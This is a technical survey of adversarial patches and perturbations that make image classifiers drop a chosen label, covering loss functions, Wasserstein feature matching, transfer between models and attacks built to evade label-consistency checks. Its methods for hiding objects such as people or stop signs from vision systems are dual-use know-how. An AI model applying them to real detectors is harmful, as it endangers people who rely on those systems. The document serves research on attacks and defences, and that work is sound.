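| Graph, MS-COCO | 92.5 (90.7) | 94.1 (90.5) |
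| Graph, PASCAL VOC | 92.1 (88.7) | 93.4 (90.4) |
| Attention, MS-COCO | 93.7 (92.3) | 94.1 (93.0) |
| Attention, PASCAL VOC | 94.2 (93.8) | 87.1 (84.9) |

The right-hand column is the closest to ordinary suppression, since the patch acts there without any help from the trigger.

Most of the effect that Jiang and colleagues found must come from the patch's pattern. They blended the patch into the sign, and their results include no grey or noise patch for comparison, but the paired conditions make it unlikely that the patch worked simply by covering the sign. Patches of the first kind covered the sign just as much without the trigger, yet left it recognisable in 90% to 94% of those tests. The trigger's presence alone does not seem to hide the sign either, because with patches of the second kind the classifier reported the sign in 92% to 98% of tests with the trigger in view.

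A third kind of patch had to hide the sign in one condition and make it be misclassified as a fire hydrant in the other. This was much harder, and both effects worked in only 31% to 53% of tests. One condition succeeded 80% to 90% of the time and the other 32% to 56%, but the paper is inconsistent about which was which. The description of the set-up assigns hiding to the less successful condition, whereas the discussion of the results attributes the low figures to misclassification. In a parallel experiment on detectors, the predicted and true positions of the sign overlapped least in the condition that succeeded more often. Low overlap is expected when a sign is hidden, so this supports the discussion. If the same holds for the classifiers, hiding remained easier than misclassification even when one patch had to do both.

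The high success rates are limited evidence, and all of them are for a single class. The tables have no figures for changes in the other labels and no breakdown by patch size. PASCAL VOC has no class for stop signs or fire hydrants, and the description of the experiment does not explain how a classifier reported them on its images. The MS-COCO figures are not all whole percentages, as they would be with one test on each of 100 images, so they must come from several tests per image or from fewer images. With 100 independent tests, the margin of error around 93% would be about 5 points, which is more than the difference between the two classifiers on MS-COCO.

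It is also unclear which loss produced the results. The printed formula sums w_i Y_i log σ(z_i) over the classes, where w_i is a weight and Y_i is 1 for a label the attacker wants reported and 0 for one to be hidden. With Y_i = 0 the stop sign's term vanishes, so the sum does not push its logit down. The usual cross-entropy has a second part, −(1 − Y_i) log(1 − σ(z_i)), which equals log(1 + e^z) for a hidden label. Jiang and colleagues presumably used the complete version. Their results show that an attacker can suppress a label by optimising against a multi-label classifier's output, but not which of the losses in the first table does it best.

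### Two objections

Labarbarie and colleagues raise two objections to patches of this kind that have a destination class, including later ones that an image generator makes look like a flower. Both objections also apply to patches that suppress a class.

Their first complaint is that the loss depends heavily on the boundary of one model. In the simplest classifier design, every loss in the table pushes the features in the same direction, straight against the source model's weights for the label. Another model learns different weights. Suppose a victim model computes the same features, which favors the attack, and its weights for "dog" have the same length but point 60 degrees away. The victim's logit then falls by only half as much. A patch that lowers the source model's logit from 4 to −1 lowers the victim's from 4 to 1.5, and the victim still reports a dog with a probability of 0.82. The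 results of Jiang and colleagues are consistent with this. When they tested the first two kinds of patch on the other classifier, which differed mainly in its decoder, success fell to between 33% and 41%.

A larger margin would keep the gradient strong for longer, but this wouldn't make a direction that suits the source model any better for the victim, and the evidence that it helps is discouraging. In the example, the victim would lose the label once the source model's logit fell below −4. The gradient of cross-entropy is only 0.018 at that point, whereas the logit loss, or a hinge with a margin above 4, would still have its full gradient. Yet among the patches with a destination class that Labarbarie and colleagues compared, one that maximised the logit transferred less well on average to other models than one that maximised the log-probability.

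The second objection is that a boundary loss only requires the features to land on the "absent" side, which extends without limit. That side includes the features of ordinary photographs without dogs, but also combinations that no natural image would produce, and the loss does not steer the patch towards the former. The logit loss is the most exposed to this problem because it rewards moving the features ever further from the boundary, while a hinge loss stops at its margin. In regions where the classifier has seen no training images, its other labels may change unpredictably, and a second model may respond differently to the same patch.

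This objection may be weaker for suppression than for patches with a destination class. A network outputs "toaster" only in response to fairly specific features, but it outputs "absent" for most classes in most images, so strange features could well cause two models to omit the same label. No experiment described here tests this. Transfer results alone cannot test it, because both objections imply that a patch will work less well on a model it was not made for. Separating the two would require measuring how far the features of patched images are from those of natural images without the label, and checking whether the patches with the smallest distances also transfer best.

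## How does matching a distribution of features work instead?

Labarbarie and colleagues respond to both objections by removing the classifier's output from the loss. They optimise the patch so that the distribution of features across many patched images resembles the distribution across real photographs of the destination class. Their method generalises a simpler one that targets the features of a single photograph.

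### Pulling every image to one point

Inkawhich and co-workers introduced the feature-point objective in 2019 for faint changes to a whole image. The attacker chooses one photograph of the destination class, records its features y, and alters another image until its features come close to y. Labarbarie and colleagues adapted this to universal patches as a comparison for their own method. If n patched images have features x_1, …, x_n, the loss is

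L_point = (1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i − y‖²

where ‖x_i − y‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists of features.

This loss is zero only if all the patched images have identical features. Suppose three patched images have one feature each, with values 0, 1 and 5, and y is 3. The squared distances from y are 9, 4 and 4, so the loss is their average, 5.67. The mean of the three features is 2, and its squared distance from y contributes only 1 to the loss. The other 4.67 is the variance between the images. To remove it, a single patch would have to give a beach, a kitchen and a street the same features, even though real photographs of the destination class also differ from one another.

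### Matching one set to another

Suppose the attacker instead has three reference photographs with features 2, 3 and 4. Each patched image is now paired with a different reference photograph, and the loss is the mean squared distance between paired features, using the pairing that minimizes this mean. When each feature is a single number, sorting both lists gives that pairing, so 0 goes with 2, 1 with 3, and 5 with 4. The squared distances are 4, 4 and 1, with a mean of 3. Swapping the matches for 0 and 1 would raise the mean to 3.67.

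The matching loss is zero when the patched features are 2, 3 and 4, in any order. The feature-point loss is still 0.67 for those values, so training on it would still move all three toward 3. If they all reach 3, the feature-point loss is zero but the matching loss is 0.67, because the patched features no longer vary like those of the reference photographs.

The matching loss is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018) explains it as the least cost of transporting one distribution onto another, when moving a point costs the square of the distance it travels. For n patched images and m reference images with features y_1, …, y_m, it is

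W₂² = min over π of Σ_ij π_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖²

Here π_ij is the share of the total weight moved from x_i to y_j. The shares leaving each patched image sum to 1/n, and those arriving at each reference image sum to 1/m. With 50 patched images and 100 references, the weight from each patched image therefore goes to at least two references. If there is only one reference, all the weight goes to it and the formula becomes the feature-point loss, so the older method is a special case of the newer one.

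A more familiar way to compare distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on how much probability each gives to the same values. In the example it is infinite because the two sets have no value in common, and it stays infinite if the patch moves the first image from 0 to 1. The same move reduces the squared Wasserstein distance from 3 to 2, which gives the optimiser a direction to follow. Labarbarie and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance partly for this reason.

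*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses the same distance to limit how far an attacker may move brightness between the pixels of one image. Distribution matching uses it to compare sets of features, not to limit the pixels of the patch.

### Sorting along random directions

Real features are lists of hundreds of numbers, and such lists have no natural order to sort by. There are about 3 × 10^64 ways to pair fifty patched images with fifty references. Linear programming finds the pairing with the smallest total distance without trying them all, but in the worst case its running time grows as n³ log n, where n is the number of patched images.

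The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids this by going back to single numbers. The computer draws a random direction θ (a unit vector) and projects each feature list x_i onto it, which gives one number, θ · x_i. It does the same for the references, sorts both lists of numbers, pairs them by rank and averages the squared differences. It repeats this for K directions and takes the mean. With d features per image, the time grows as Kdn + Kn log n, where the first term comes from the projections and the second from the sorting.

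Many directions are necessary because a single one can miss a difference. Suppose one feature is 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise, and a second does the same for a dog. The patched set has one image with neither, (0, 0), and one with both, (1, 1). The reference set has one image with only a person, (1, 0), and one with only a dog, (0, 1). Along either feature alone, both sets consist of a 0 and a 1, so the distance is zero. Along the diagonal, the patched images fall at 0 and 1.41 and both reference images at 0.71, so the squared distance is 0.5, compared with an exact squared distance of 1.

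Slicing reduces computation only for large sets. For 50 images per set, 768 features and 500 directions, the formulas give under a million steps for the exact pairing and about 19 million for the sliced distance. With 5,000 images per set, the exact pairing takes about a trillion steps and the sliced distance 2 billion. These counts ignore constant factors, but they fit the times that Labarbarie and colleagues measured with small batches. A complete optimisation took 20 minutes with the exact distance, 19 with the sliced distance and 20 with the loss of Brown and colleagues. Running the network probably takes most of the time in all three.

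Raising the number of directions, K, from 500 to 50,000 did not help. The mean success rate of patches made on one family of networks stayed between 21.4% and 22.6%, and was highest at K = 500.

### The full loss

Each optimisation step runs a batch of patched images through the encoder, the part of the network before the final classifying layer, and takes the output of one or more chosen layers. This output is a grid with a list of values at each position, and averaging over the positions gives one feature list per image and layer. The reference features come from unpatched photographs of the destination class. At each layer, the computer pairs the patched images' features with reference features so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. It then adjusts the patch to bring the patched images' features closer to their partners.

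Written out, the objective is

d̂ = arg min over d of E[ Σ_l D(μ_l, ν_l) + TV(d) ]

where μ_l is the set of patched features at layer l, ν_l is the reference set, and D is the squared Wasserstein distance, exact or sliced. TV is the smoothness term from before, which Labarbarie and colleagues gave a tenth of the weight of the distance after rescaling both gradients.

With squared distance, the pull on each image is proportional to its distance from its partner. The images at 0 and 1 in the example each contribute 40% of the total pull, and the image at 5 contributes 20%. Unlike with a hinge loss, the pull continues after the classifier's answer changes, until the features reach their partners, so an image that has already lost its label still affects the patch. Plain distances would give every image the same pull. The choice made little difference in a test on patches from one network, where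 mean success was 24.7% with plain distances and 24.0% with squares.

### Which layers to match

To choose the layers, Labarbarie and colleagues made patches on Swin networks, a family of image classifiers built from four blocks. They compared features after the second block, after the third, and at the last layer of the encoder. The table gives the mean targeted success rate on networks other than the source model, across nine destination classes and patches 70 to 90 pixels wide. Such patches cover 10% to 16% of a standard 224 by 224 pixel input. Without a patch, the rate was 0.1%.

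| Layers matched | Exact distance | Sliced distance |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 21.14% | 21.64% |
| Third block | 17.31% | 12.45% |
| Third block and last layer | 23.47% | 19.66% |
| Second block, third block and last layer | 14.66% | 11.82% |

Adding the second block clearly hurt the results with both distances, and matching it alone with the sliced distance gave only 0.2%. The benefit of adding the third block is doubtful, because it raised the mean by 2.3 points with the exact distance but lowered it by 2.0 with the sliced one. Changing the number of projections, which should matter little, moved the sliced result by about a point. The tests produced one patch per class and source model, so they don't show how much the figures would vary from run to run.

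Labarbarie and colleagues attribute the importance of the last layer to its place directly before the linear classifier. It therefore has to separate the classes, whereas most earlier layers represent the destination class poorly. Averaging over spatial positions may also contribute. In an early layer, each position depends on a fairly small part of the image, so a patch in one corner can change only some of the averaged values. A third possible reason is that the sum over layers is unweighted, so a layer with large feature values may dominate the rest.

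### One reference image or many

In an appendix, Labarbarie and colleagues tested how much the feature-point method depends on which photograph the attacker picks. They chose three target points at random for the class "Australian terrier" and optimised a 60-pixel patch for each, first on ResNet-50 and then on Swin-T, the smallest Swin network. The table compares these patches' mean targeted success rates across seven groups of networks with the rate for distribution matching.

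| Source model | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.10% | 8.12% | 9.89% | 9.94% |
| Swin-T | 1.72% | 8.30% | 0.11% | 16.05% |

On ResNet-50, the best point did as well as the full distribution, so the distribution's advantage there came from avoiding a bad choice of point. On Swin-T, even the best point was only about half as effective as the distribution. An attacker could try several points and keep the best, but could not always identify it from the loss alone. With the first point on ResNet-50, the optimisation converged but the patch had no effect. The test covers one class and three points per network, which is enough to show that matching a single point is unstable but not how often it fails.

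They also varied the size of the reference set from 1 to 900 images, with five random draws of each size and three destination classes. Average success rose with the number of images. The method therefore needs many photographs of the destination class, which they consider a practical limitation.

It would be useful to compare distribution matching with targeting a single point at the average of the reference features. Suppose the patch could only add the same amount to every image's features. In the example, adding 1 would minimize either loss, by raising the patched average from 2 to the reference average of 3. The feature-point loss would then be 4.67 and the matching loss 2, but the patch would be the same. Distribution matching can improve on the average point only to the extent that the patch affects different images differently. The published comparison uses the features of individual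 photographs as its points, so it doesn't separate the benefit of matching a whole set from that of having a typical target.

### What the distance guarantees about the output

A matching loss does not use the weights of the last layer, so a patch made with it should still work when those weights change. Labarbarie and colleagues checked this by training a new linear classifier on Swin-T's existing encoder. The new classifier was as accurate as the original but had different weights. The targeted success of the patch based on Brown and colleagues' objective fell by 61%, and that of the patch based on LaVAN, the method of Karmon and colleagues, fell by 43%. For distribution matching, it fell by 5.6% with the exact distance and 0.3% with the sliced one. This directly supports the first objection in the previous section, that boundary losses produce patches that depend on one model's decision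 boundary. Both networks used the same encoder, so the test does not show how well one encoder's features substitute for another's.

The mathematics gives a reason for the result. In the simplest classifier design, the logits of two images for class c differ by w_c · (x − y), which is never more than the length of w_c times the distance between their features. The same therefore holds for the two sets:

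W₂(patched logits, reference logits) ≤ ‖w_c‖ × W₂(patched features, reference features)

This is true for every class and for any weights a new last layer might have. If the distance between the features is small, all the patched logits must be distributed much like those of the reference images.

For suppression, the inequality gives a minimum success rate. Suppose none of the reference images contains a dog and their "dog" logits are all −5 or lower. Suppose also that the weights for "dog" have length 2 and the Wasserstein distance between the features is 1.2. At a threshold of 0.5, a patched image keeps the label only if its logit is at least 0, which is at least 5 above its partner's. The mean squared difference between partners' logits is at most (2 × 1.2)², or 5.76. Since a difference of 5 or more has a square of at least 25, it can occur in at most 5.76 / 25, or about 23%, of the images.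 The patch therefore removes the label from at least about 77% of them.

The reverse does not hold, because a patch can suppress a label in every image while the distance stays large. With the same weights, moving the features 2.5 units in the right direction is enough to lower a logit from 4 to −1. Distribution matching also requires the features to match the reference set in every other respect. A small patch may not be able to do that, and much of its limited effect could go into changes unrelated to the label.

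An attention-based decoder, like the one Jiang and colleagues tested, complicates the guarantee because it does not work from the average features, so two images with the same average can produce different logits. The distance also has to be judged against a baseline, because two random batches of real photographs without dogs will not have identical features. Even a perfect patch would therefore leave a distance above zero.

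### A reference set for a missing label

The published method needs a destination class, while suppression only requires a label to disappear. No study appears to have applied distribution matching to suppression in a multi-label classifier. Pol Labarbarie's doctoral thesis, defended in December 2024, comes close. According to the summary in *Thèses de doctorat, HDR et post-docs* (2024), a catalogue from the French aerospace research agency ONERA, his patches for classifiers still steer images towards a chosen class. He also studies suppression in object detectors and argues that the usual evaluation is flawed. Existing patches failed a stricter test, which requires the correct detection of the attacked object to disappear. The test seems to concern patches transferred to unfamiliar detectors. The summary gives no figures and does not name the patches, so it is unclear whether the finding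 applies to results like those of Thys and Wu.

Which reference set to use for suppression is therefore an open question, and the arguments about it rest on the formula rather than on experiments. The simplest choice would be a random sample of photographs without the suppressed label, but these also differ in other ways from photographs with the label, and the loss would push the patch to reproduce those differences too.

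Suppose an attacker wants to suppress "person", and two features record people and dogs, each with 4 for present and −4 for absent. Ten patched photographs all show a person, and five also show a dog. The reference set is ten random photographs without people, one of which shows a dog. The initial loss is 89.6, with 64 from the person feature and 25.6 from the dog feature. A patch that changed the person feature to −4 in every image but didn't affect the dog feature would still have a loss of 25.6. It could eliminate that loss only by changing the dog feature from 4 to −4 in four images. If nine of the reference photographs showed dogs, it would have to change the dog feature from −4 to 4 in four images instead.

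A better reference set would have the same label sets as the patched images, minus the target label. For example, a photograph of a person and a dog would be matched with a photograph of a dog alone. In the example, five of the ten references would then show a dog, and the loss would start at 64 and reach zero once the people were gone. The inequality for the logits applies to every class, so a small distance would also keep the overall distribution of the other logits close to normal. The same loss would therefore discourage changes to the other labels without needing a separate term for each one.

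It would not protect the labels of individual images, though. If one patched photograph contains a dog and another a cat, the loss is also zero when the first comes to resemble the cat reference and the second the dog reference. The cheapest pairing makes this unlikely, since the dog photograph normally starts out closer to the dog reference. To rule it out, the attacker could calculate a separate distance for each combination S of other labels:

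L = Σ_S q_S × W₂²(patched images with S and the label, reference images with S alone)

where q_S is the share of patched images in that group. But a batch of 50 images divided among ten groups leaves about five in each, and in the single-label experiments larger reference sets gave better results. Many combinations are also rare in any dataset. A photograph of a person with no other listed object would need a reference with no listed objects at all, and datasets contain few of those because their makers collect photographs for the objects in them. A compromise would be to match how often each of the common labels occurs and ignore the exact combinations.

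Some combinations of related labels have no real photographs to use as references. If the list includes both "boat" and "vehicle", no correctly labelled photograph has the label "vehicle" without showing a boat or some other vehicle. When a boat is the only vehicle in a picture, the reference images would therefore lead the patch to remove both labels, as the semantic success rate of Mahmood and Elhamifar requires.

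Even a reference set with perfectly matched labels can differ in its scenes. Photographs of chairs without people may come mostly from furniture catalogues, and photographs of chairs with people from homes and cafés. An attacker could avoid this by editing each photograph to erase the person and using the features of the edited copy, x̃_i, as the target:

L_edit = (1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i − x̃_i‖²

This is a feature-point loss with a different point for each image. Because the pairing is fixed in advance, the loss cannot be lower than the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which uses the closest pairing. The fixed pairing keeps each dog in its own picture and needs no supply of rare combinations. The main risk is that the editing software leaves traces in the filled-in area, and the patch would then learn to imitate those traces.

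| Reference | What the loss may change besides the label | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random images without the label | How often other labels appear, and the scenes | Few; such images are plentiful |
| Images with matching label sets | The scenes | Rare combinations of labels |
| Edited copies of the same images | Traces of the editing | Erasing the object convincingly |

### Pushing away from the label

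An attacker could also drive the features away from those of images that have the label, without using a reference set. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) developed a version of this that makes faint changes to whole images and targets single-label classifiers. They reason that different models agree on images that resemble their training data and are less reliable on images that don't. Moving an image out of its own class's distribution should therefore make many models misclassify it, even if the attacker doesn't steer it toward a particular class, and moving it into another class's distribution should make them predict that class.

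Zhu and colleagues make an image less typical of its class without using the Wasserstein distance. They first fine-tune the source model so that the gradient of log p(y | x), the log-probability of the label given the image, matches the gradient of log p(x | y), which shows how an image must change to become more typical of the class. The attacker then changes the image in small steps against the second gradient. A separate test for unusual inputs confirmed that the altered images had left the distribution of normal photographs. Zhu and colleagues report better transfer than earlier methods, both with and without a destination class.

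The second objection to boundary losses is that they may push features into regions where no natural image lies. Zhu and colleagues did this deliberately, and their attacks transferred better. This lends some support to the suggestion that unusual features are less of a problem for suppressing a class than for making a classifier report a chosen one. The evidence is indirect because they attacked single-label classifiers.

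Moving features away from a distribution does not control where they end up, so a patch meant to remove one label and keep the rest may also damage the evidence for the other labels. *Carpet-bombing patch* describes a patch that attacks a network's features without knowledge of its task. The patch reduced accuracy on ImageNet, mean average precision in object detection on PASCAL VOC, and the accuracy of a network that segments street scenes. Because it disrupted three different tasks, it probably damages features that many classes share.

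## Can one label be removed while the others stay?

An attacker who computes a separate change for each image can usually remove a chosen label and keep all the others. A single change designed to work on many images typically alters one to three other labels as well. Both findings come from experiments with faint changes spread over the whole image, and no experiment described here has measured whether the other labels stay when a patch removes one.

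### Why labels move together

In the simplest classifier design, pushing the shared features straight against the weights for "person" also changes the "bicycle" logit:

Δz_bicycle = Δz_person × (w_bicycle · w_person) / ‖w_person‖²

If the weight vectors for "person" and "bicycle" have the same length and are 60 degrees apart, the "bicycle" logit falls by half as much as the "person" logit. Lowering "person" from 4 to −1 then lowers "bicycle" by 2.5, which removes the "bicycle" label from every image where its logit was below 2.5.

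Training can strengthen links between labels, because some objects and scenes often appear together. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys how classifiers use these patterns. For example, a board in a snowy scene is probably a snowboard, and one in a street is probably a skateboard. A classifier that has learned to rely on the snow may also stop predicting "snowboard" when a patch suppresses "snow".

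Graph-based classifiers such as ML-GCN build links between labels into the labels' weights. Each label starts as a word vector, and a network mixes it with the vectors of related labels to produce the label's weights. Suppose two labels start with perpendicular vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the mixing gives each 70% of its own vector and 30% of the other's. The resulting weights, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), are only 44 degrees apart. By the formula above, suppressing one label would now lower the other's logit by 72% as much as its own. Some older classifiers predicted labels one at a time and used each prediction as an input for the next, so suppressing an early label could change later predictions.

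Attacking one label can also change others in classifiers without a built-in label graph. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) attacked one label at a time and ignored the rest. They added 15 broader classes, such as "vehicle", to the usual 20 in PASCAL VOC. The attack flipped 4.9% of the other labels on ML-GCN, 4.6% on a classifier trained with ASL, and 5.3% on ML-Decoder, which uses attention to gather evidence for each label. On NUS-WIDE, ML-GCN had the lowest rate of the three.

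### Two losses, and why the second can stall

The simplest loss for removing a label s is its log-probability, log σ(z_s), which the attacker minimises. To protect the other labels, the attacker can add their ordinary cross-entropy losses ℓ_c, which rise when the classifier becomes less sure of its original decisions:

L = log σ(z_s) + Σ_(c≠s) ℓ_c

In Song's terms, the first loss leaves the protected set B empty and the second puts every other label in it.

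The second loss can stall for two reasons. One is that the absent labels can outweigh the chosen label because there are so many of them. The derivative of log σ(z_s) is 1 − σ(z_s), so the chosen label's gradient is only 0.018 when its logit is 4. OpenImages, a photograph collection, has 9,600 labels in the version that Mahmood and Elhamifar used. If each absent label has a probability of 0.1%, their gradients could add up to as much as 9.6, over 500 times that of the chosen label. In practice they partly cancel, because different labels depend on different pixels. Cross-entropy towards "absent", the first loss in the earlier table, would give the chosen label a gradient of 0.98 at the same logit and considerably reduce the imbalance.

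The other reason is that removing the label can conflict with preserving the others. Let g be the direction in pixel space that suppresses the label fastest, and h the direction that raises the loss on the other labels fastest. If g and h are similar, most steps that remove the label also damage the others. Mahmood and Elhamifar call this a negative correlation, which fits if one compares g with −h, the direction that lowers the loss on the other labels fastest. They suspect that the cause is spurious correlations between labels that the model learned in training.

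### Projecting the conflict away

Their solution is to remove the part of g that lies along h:

g′ = g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h

If an image has only two pixels, with g = (2, 1) and h = (1, 0), then g · h = 2 and ‖h‖² = 1, so g′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The table shows, to a first approximation, what a step of length 1 does in several directions.

| Direction of the step | Progress on the chosen label | Rise in the loss on the others |
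|---|---|---|
| g, ignoring the others | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| g − h, adding the losses with weight 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| g − 4h, adding them with weight 4 | −1.34 | −0.89 |
| g′, projected | 1 | 0 |

Adding the losses with a weight of 1 does little to protect the other labels, and a weight of 4 makes the classifier more confident of the label the patch is meant to suppress. The projection is equivalent to choosing the right weight at each step, which here is 2. It also doesn't depend on the length of h. If h were (10, 0), adding the losses with a weight of 1 would give (−8, 1), which again raises confidence in the target label, but the projection would still be (0, 1).

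Protecting the other labels slows the attack. If θ is the angle between g and h, the projected step makes sin θ times the progress of the unprotected one. On OpenImages, Mahmood and Elhamifar found that most pairs of gradients had a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so projection would leave at most 60% of the original speed for those pairs. They projected only when the correlation was below −0.85. Otherwise they scaled both gradients to the same length and added them.

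The table compares three ways of treating the other labels on OpenImages, to separate the effect of the projection from the rest of the method. The classifier was trained with ASL, and no pixel could change by more than 5% of its range. Each cell gives the share of images in which all the chosen labels changed, followed by the share of unrelated labels that flipped in those images.

| Treatment of other labels | One chosen label | Five chosen labels |
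|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 100%; 0.53% | 98.1%; 0.88% |
| Losses added | 91.4%; 0.30% | 10.1%; 0.02% |
| Projection | 100%; 0.32% | 96.5%; 0.06% |

The drop from 91% to 10% is strong evidence for the conflict, but it occurs when several labels are chosen, whereas suppression targets only one. On PASCAL VOC, adding the losses changed a single chosen label in over 99% of images on all three classifiers, with flip rates within 0.3 points of the projection's. The projection helped most clearly with a single label on ML-Decoder with NUS-WIDE, where success rose from 73.6% to 95.1%. Its flip rate on OpenImages was 0.32%, which is still about 31 labels per image.

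Some changes to other labels remain partly because the projection protects only their total loss. If a step weakens the evidence for "dog" and raises the classifier's confidence that there is no sheep, the total can stay the same while "dog" disappears. A stricter attack in the comparison, based on linear programming, set a separate condition for each label. On PASCAL VOC, it flipped only 0.1% of the other labels when it succeeded, but it succeeded on just 16% to 56% of images. Mahmood and Elhamifar suggest that often no change could meet all the conditions.

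### Controlling every logit at once

The other logits don't have to stay constant, since a label survives as long as its logit remains on the same side of the threshold. The attack in *JMA* takes advantage of this. It collects the gradients of all the logits with respect to the pixels as the rows of a matrix J. If the network were linear, the smallest change to the image that shifts the logits by a chosen list of amounts d would be

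δ = Jᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ d

Many lists d produce the desired output, and the algorithm finds the one with the smallest δ. Since networks are only roughly linear, the algorithm may have to take a small step and then repeat the calculation.

In the two-pixel example, suppose "person" has a logit of 4 and "dog", the only other label, has a logit of 1. A change (a, b) lowers "person" by 2a + b and "dog" by a. The smallest change that brings "person" down to the threshold of zero is (1.6, 0.8), with length 1.79, but it lowers "dog" by 1.6 and removes that label too. Keeping "dog" at exactly 1 requires (0, 4), with length 4. If "dog" can fall to the threshold, the smallest change is (1, 2), with length 2.24, so most of the extra length came from holding the "dog" logit fixed. However, a slight disturbance could then remove "dog", because its logit is right at the threshold.

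In a test on PASCAL VOC 2012 with Inception v3, the attacker's target outputs came from the training set and differed from the original outputs by about two labels on average. The new attack produced every label in the target output correctly on all 200 images. Song's ML-CW did too, but took about 64 times as long. When the attacker had to flip ten random labels out of 20, the new attack succeeded on nearly 90% of images, and when it had to flip all 20, it succeeded on 26%. It also flipped ten chosen labels in every test image on MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, where the older attacks almost always failed.

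Random flips are an unfair test of Mahmood and Elhamifar's method because it looks for outputs without contradictions. *JMA* therefore also compares the two attacks on NUS-WIDE at removing every label, an average of 2.9 per image. Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack got 97.1% of the individual labels right, but it got the whole output right in only 48% of images, compared with 100% for JMA's attack. Removing a single label should be easier than removing every label from most of these images, so selective suppression is possible when the attacker can tailor the change to one image.

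*JMA* also tests LOTS, an older attack that pulls an image's logits towards the average logits of up to 20 photographs with the desired labels. On Inception v3, LOTS got 97.9% of the labels right, but it got every label right in only 66% of images. This is possibly because photographs with the same labels can look very different, as a crowded street and a football match do when both are labelled as showing people. The average of their logits may not resemble the logits of any real photograph. For the feature-point objective, this favours matching a set of reference images over matching their average, although the test used logits, not features, and attacked one image at a time.

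### Outputs that contradict themselves

Keeping every other label can also expose an attack, because a program can check for contradictions such as "vehicle" without "car" or any other kind of vehicle. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022) built such a check in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*. They used WordNet, a database of English words, to arrange the labels in a hierarchy, with "car" under "motor vehicle" and so on up to "vehicle". The local version checks the labels near the attacked one, so a defender would have to know or guess which label was attacked. The global version checks the whole hierarchy.

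The experiments covered four attacks on PASCAL VOC and NUS-WIDE, with three classifiers and pixel changes of at most 0.004, about one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. Each attack targeted one label, chosen at random from those the classifier had reported for the image. The table gives the range of detection rates among successful attacks.

| What the attack changed | Local check | Global check |
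|---|---|---|
| The chosen label, ignoring the rest | 13–44% | 37–95% |
| The chosen label, with losses added to hold the rest | 84–95% | 84–95% |
| The chosen label and its relatives, ignoring the rest | 1–19% | 37–84% |
| The chosen label and its relatives, with losses added to hold the rest | 0% | 0% |

Two attacks targeted only the chosen label, and the more selective one was easier to detect because it left in place broader labels that should have been removed too. The last attack completely evaded both checks and still changed the chosen label in 93% to 100% of images.

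The attack moves up and down the hierarchy from the chosen label to find which related labels to change. It removes a broader label unless another of that label's subclasses is still present, and it applies a similar rule to subclasses. In the hierarchy for PASCAL VOC, "person" belongs to "organism". Removing the label "person" from a photograph of someone on a sofa therefore requires removing "organism" too, unless the photograph also shows a dog.

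The global check also gives evidence that attacking one label can change others. One of the three classifiers had a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and no built-in links between labels. On PASCAL VOC, the simplest attack on it left a contradiction near the chosen label in 12.9% of successful cases, but somewhere in the label hierarchy in 42.6%. The extra 30 percentage points probably come from changes to labels unrelated to the target.

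These detection rates may not hold under other conditions. In their 2024 experiments, Mahmood and Elhamifar again attacked ML-GCN on PASCAL VOC, adding losses to keep the other labels unchanged. The attack removed the target label without a contradiction in 69% of images, compared with 5% in 2022. The later experiments allowed pixel changes of 0.01 and averaged over all the target classes. Either difference might explain part of the gap. The attack that combined projection with changes to related labels avoided contradictions in 96% to 99% of images on PASCAL VOC and 85% to 96% on NUS-WIDE.

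The 2022 paper gives no false-alarm rate for unaltered images. It was probably low in these tests, since the last attack left unrelated labels alone and would have preserved most existing contradictions. It could be higher elsewhere, because the rule that "vehicle" requires a listed type of vehicle works only if the list is complete. If "tram" isn't a class, a correct "vehicle" label for a tram would raise an alarm. The opposite case, "car" without "vehicle", is a contradiction whatever the list contains. Mahmood and Elhamifar give it as an example, but their two printed rules don't cover it. The first requires a present parent to have a present child, and the second, which is logically equivalent, requires a parent to be absent when all its children are.

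The check also needs a list with both broad and narrow classes. NUS-WIDE has both, but PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO don't (*JMA*), so Mahmood and Elhamifar added broader classes to PASCAL VOC. On the standard 80 classes of MS-COCO, a patch that removes only "person" leaves no contradiction of this kind.

### One change for many images

The closest evidence on the side effects of a universal patch comes from the universal perturbations that Mahmood and Elhamifar published in 2025. Their objective rewards a high cross-entropy loss on the chosen label and subtracts a penalty for each other label q, averaged over the training images:

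R_q = E[ max(0, −tanh(z_q × z′_q)) ]

z_q and z′_q are the label's logits before and after the change. If both have the same sign, the penalty is zero, so like *JMA* this objective lets the other logits move freely as long as they stay on the same side of the threshold. If a logit goes from 2 to −0.5, the product is −1 and the penalty is 0.76. The penalty cannot exceed 1, which stops one badly affected label from dominating. But tanh is almost flat for large values, so once a logit has gone from 4 to −4, the penalty does almost nothing to bring it back.

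The experiments used 25 classes from NUS-WIDE, 40 from MS-COCO and 100 from OpenImages, with pixel changes of up to 5% of the range. When each label on NUS-WIDE had its own perturbation, 6.2% of the other labels flipped on a classifier trained with ASL and 2.9% on ML-Decoder. On MS-COCO, 7.4% flipped on ML-Decoder, slightly above the 6.5% reported earlier for ASL. If these rates cover only the classes in the experiment, an average of 0.7 to 2.9 other labels flipped per image.

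A heavier penalty caused fewer of the other labels to flip but also made the attack succeed less often. On NUS-WIDE, doubling the penalty's weight lowered the flip rate for the other 24 labels from 6.5% to 4.4%, and the share of images in which the chosen label changed fell from 99.1% to 93.1%. On average, about one other label still flipped in each successfully attacked image.

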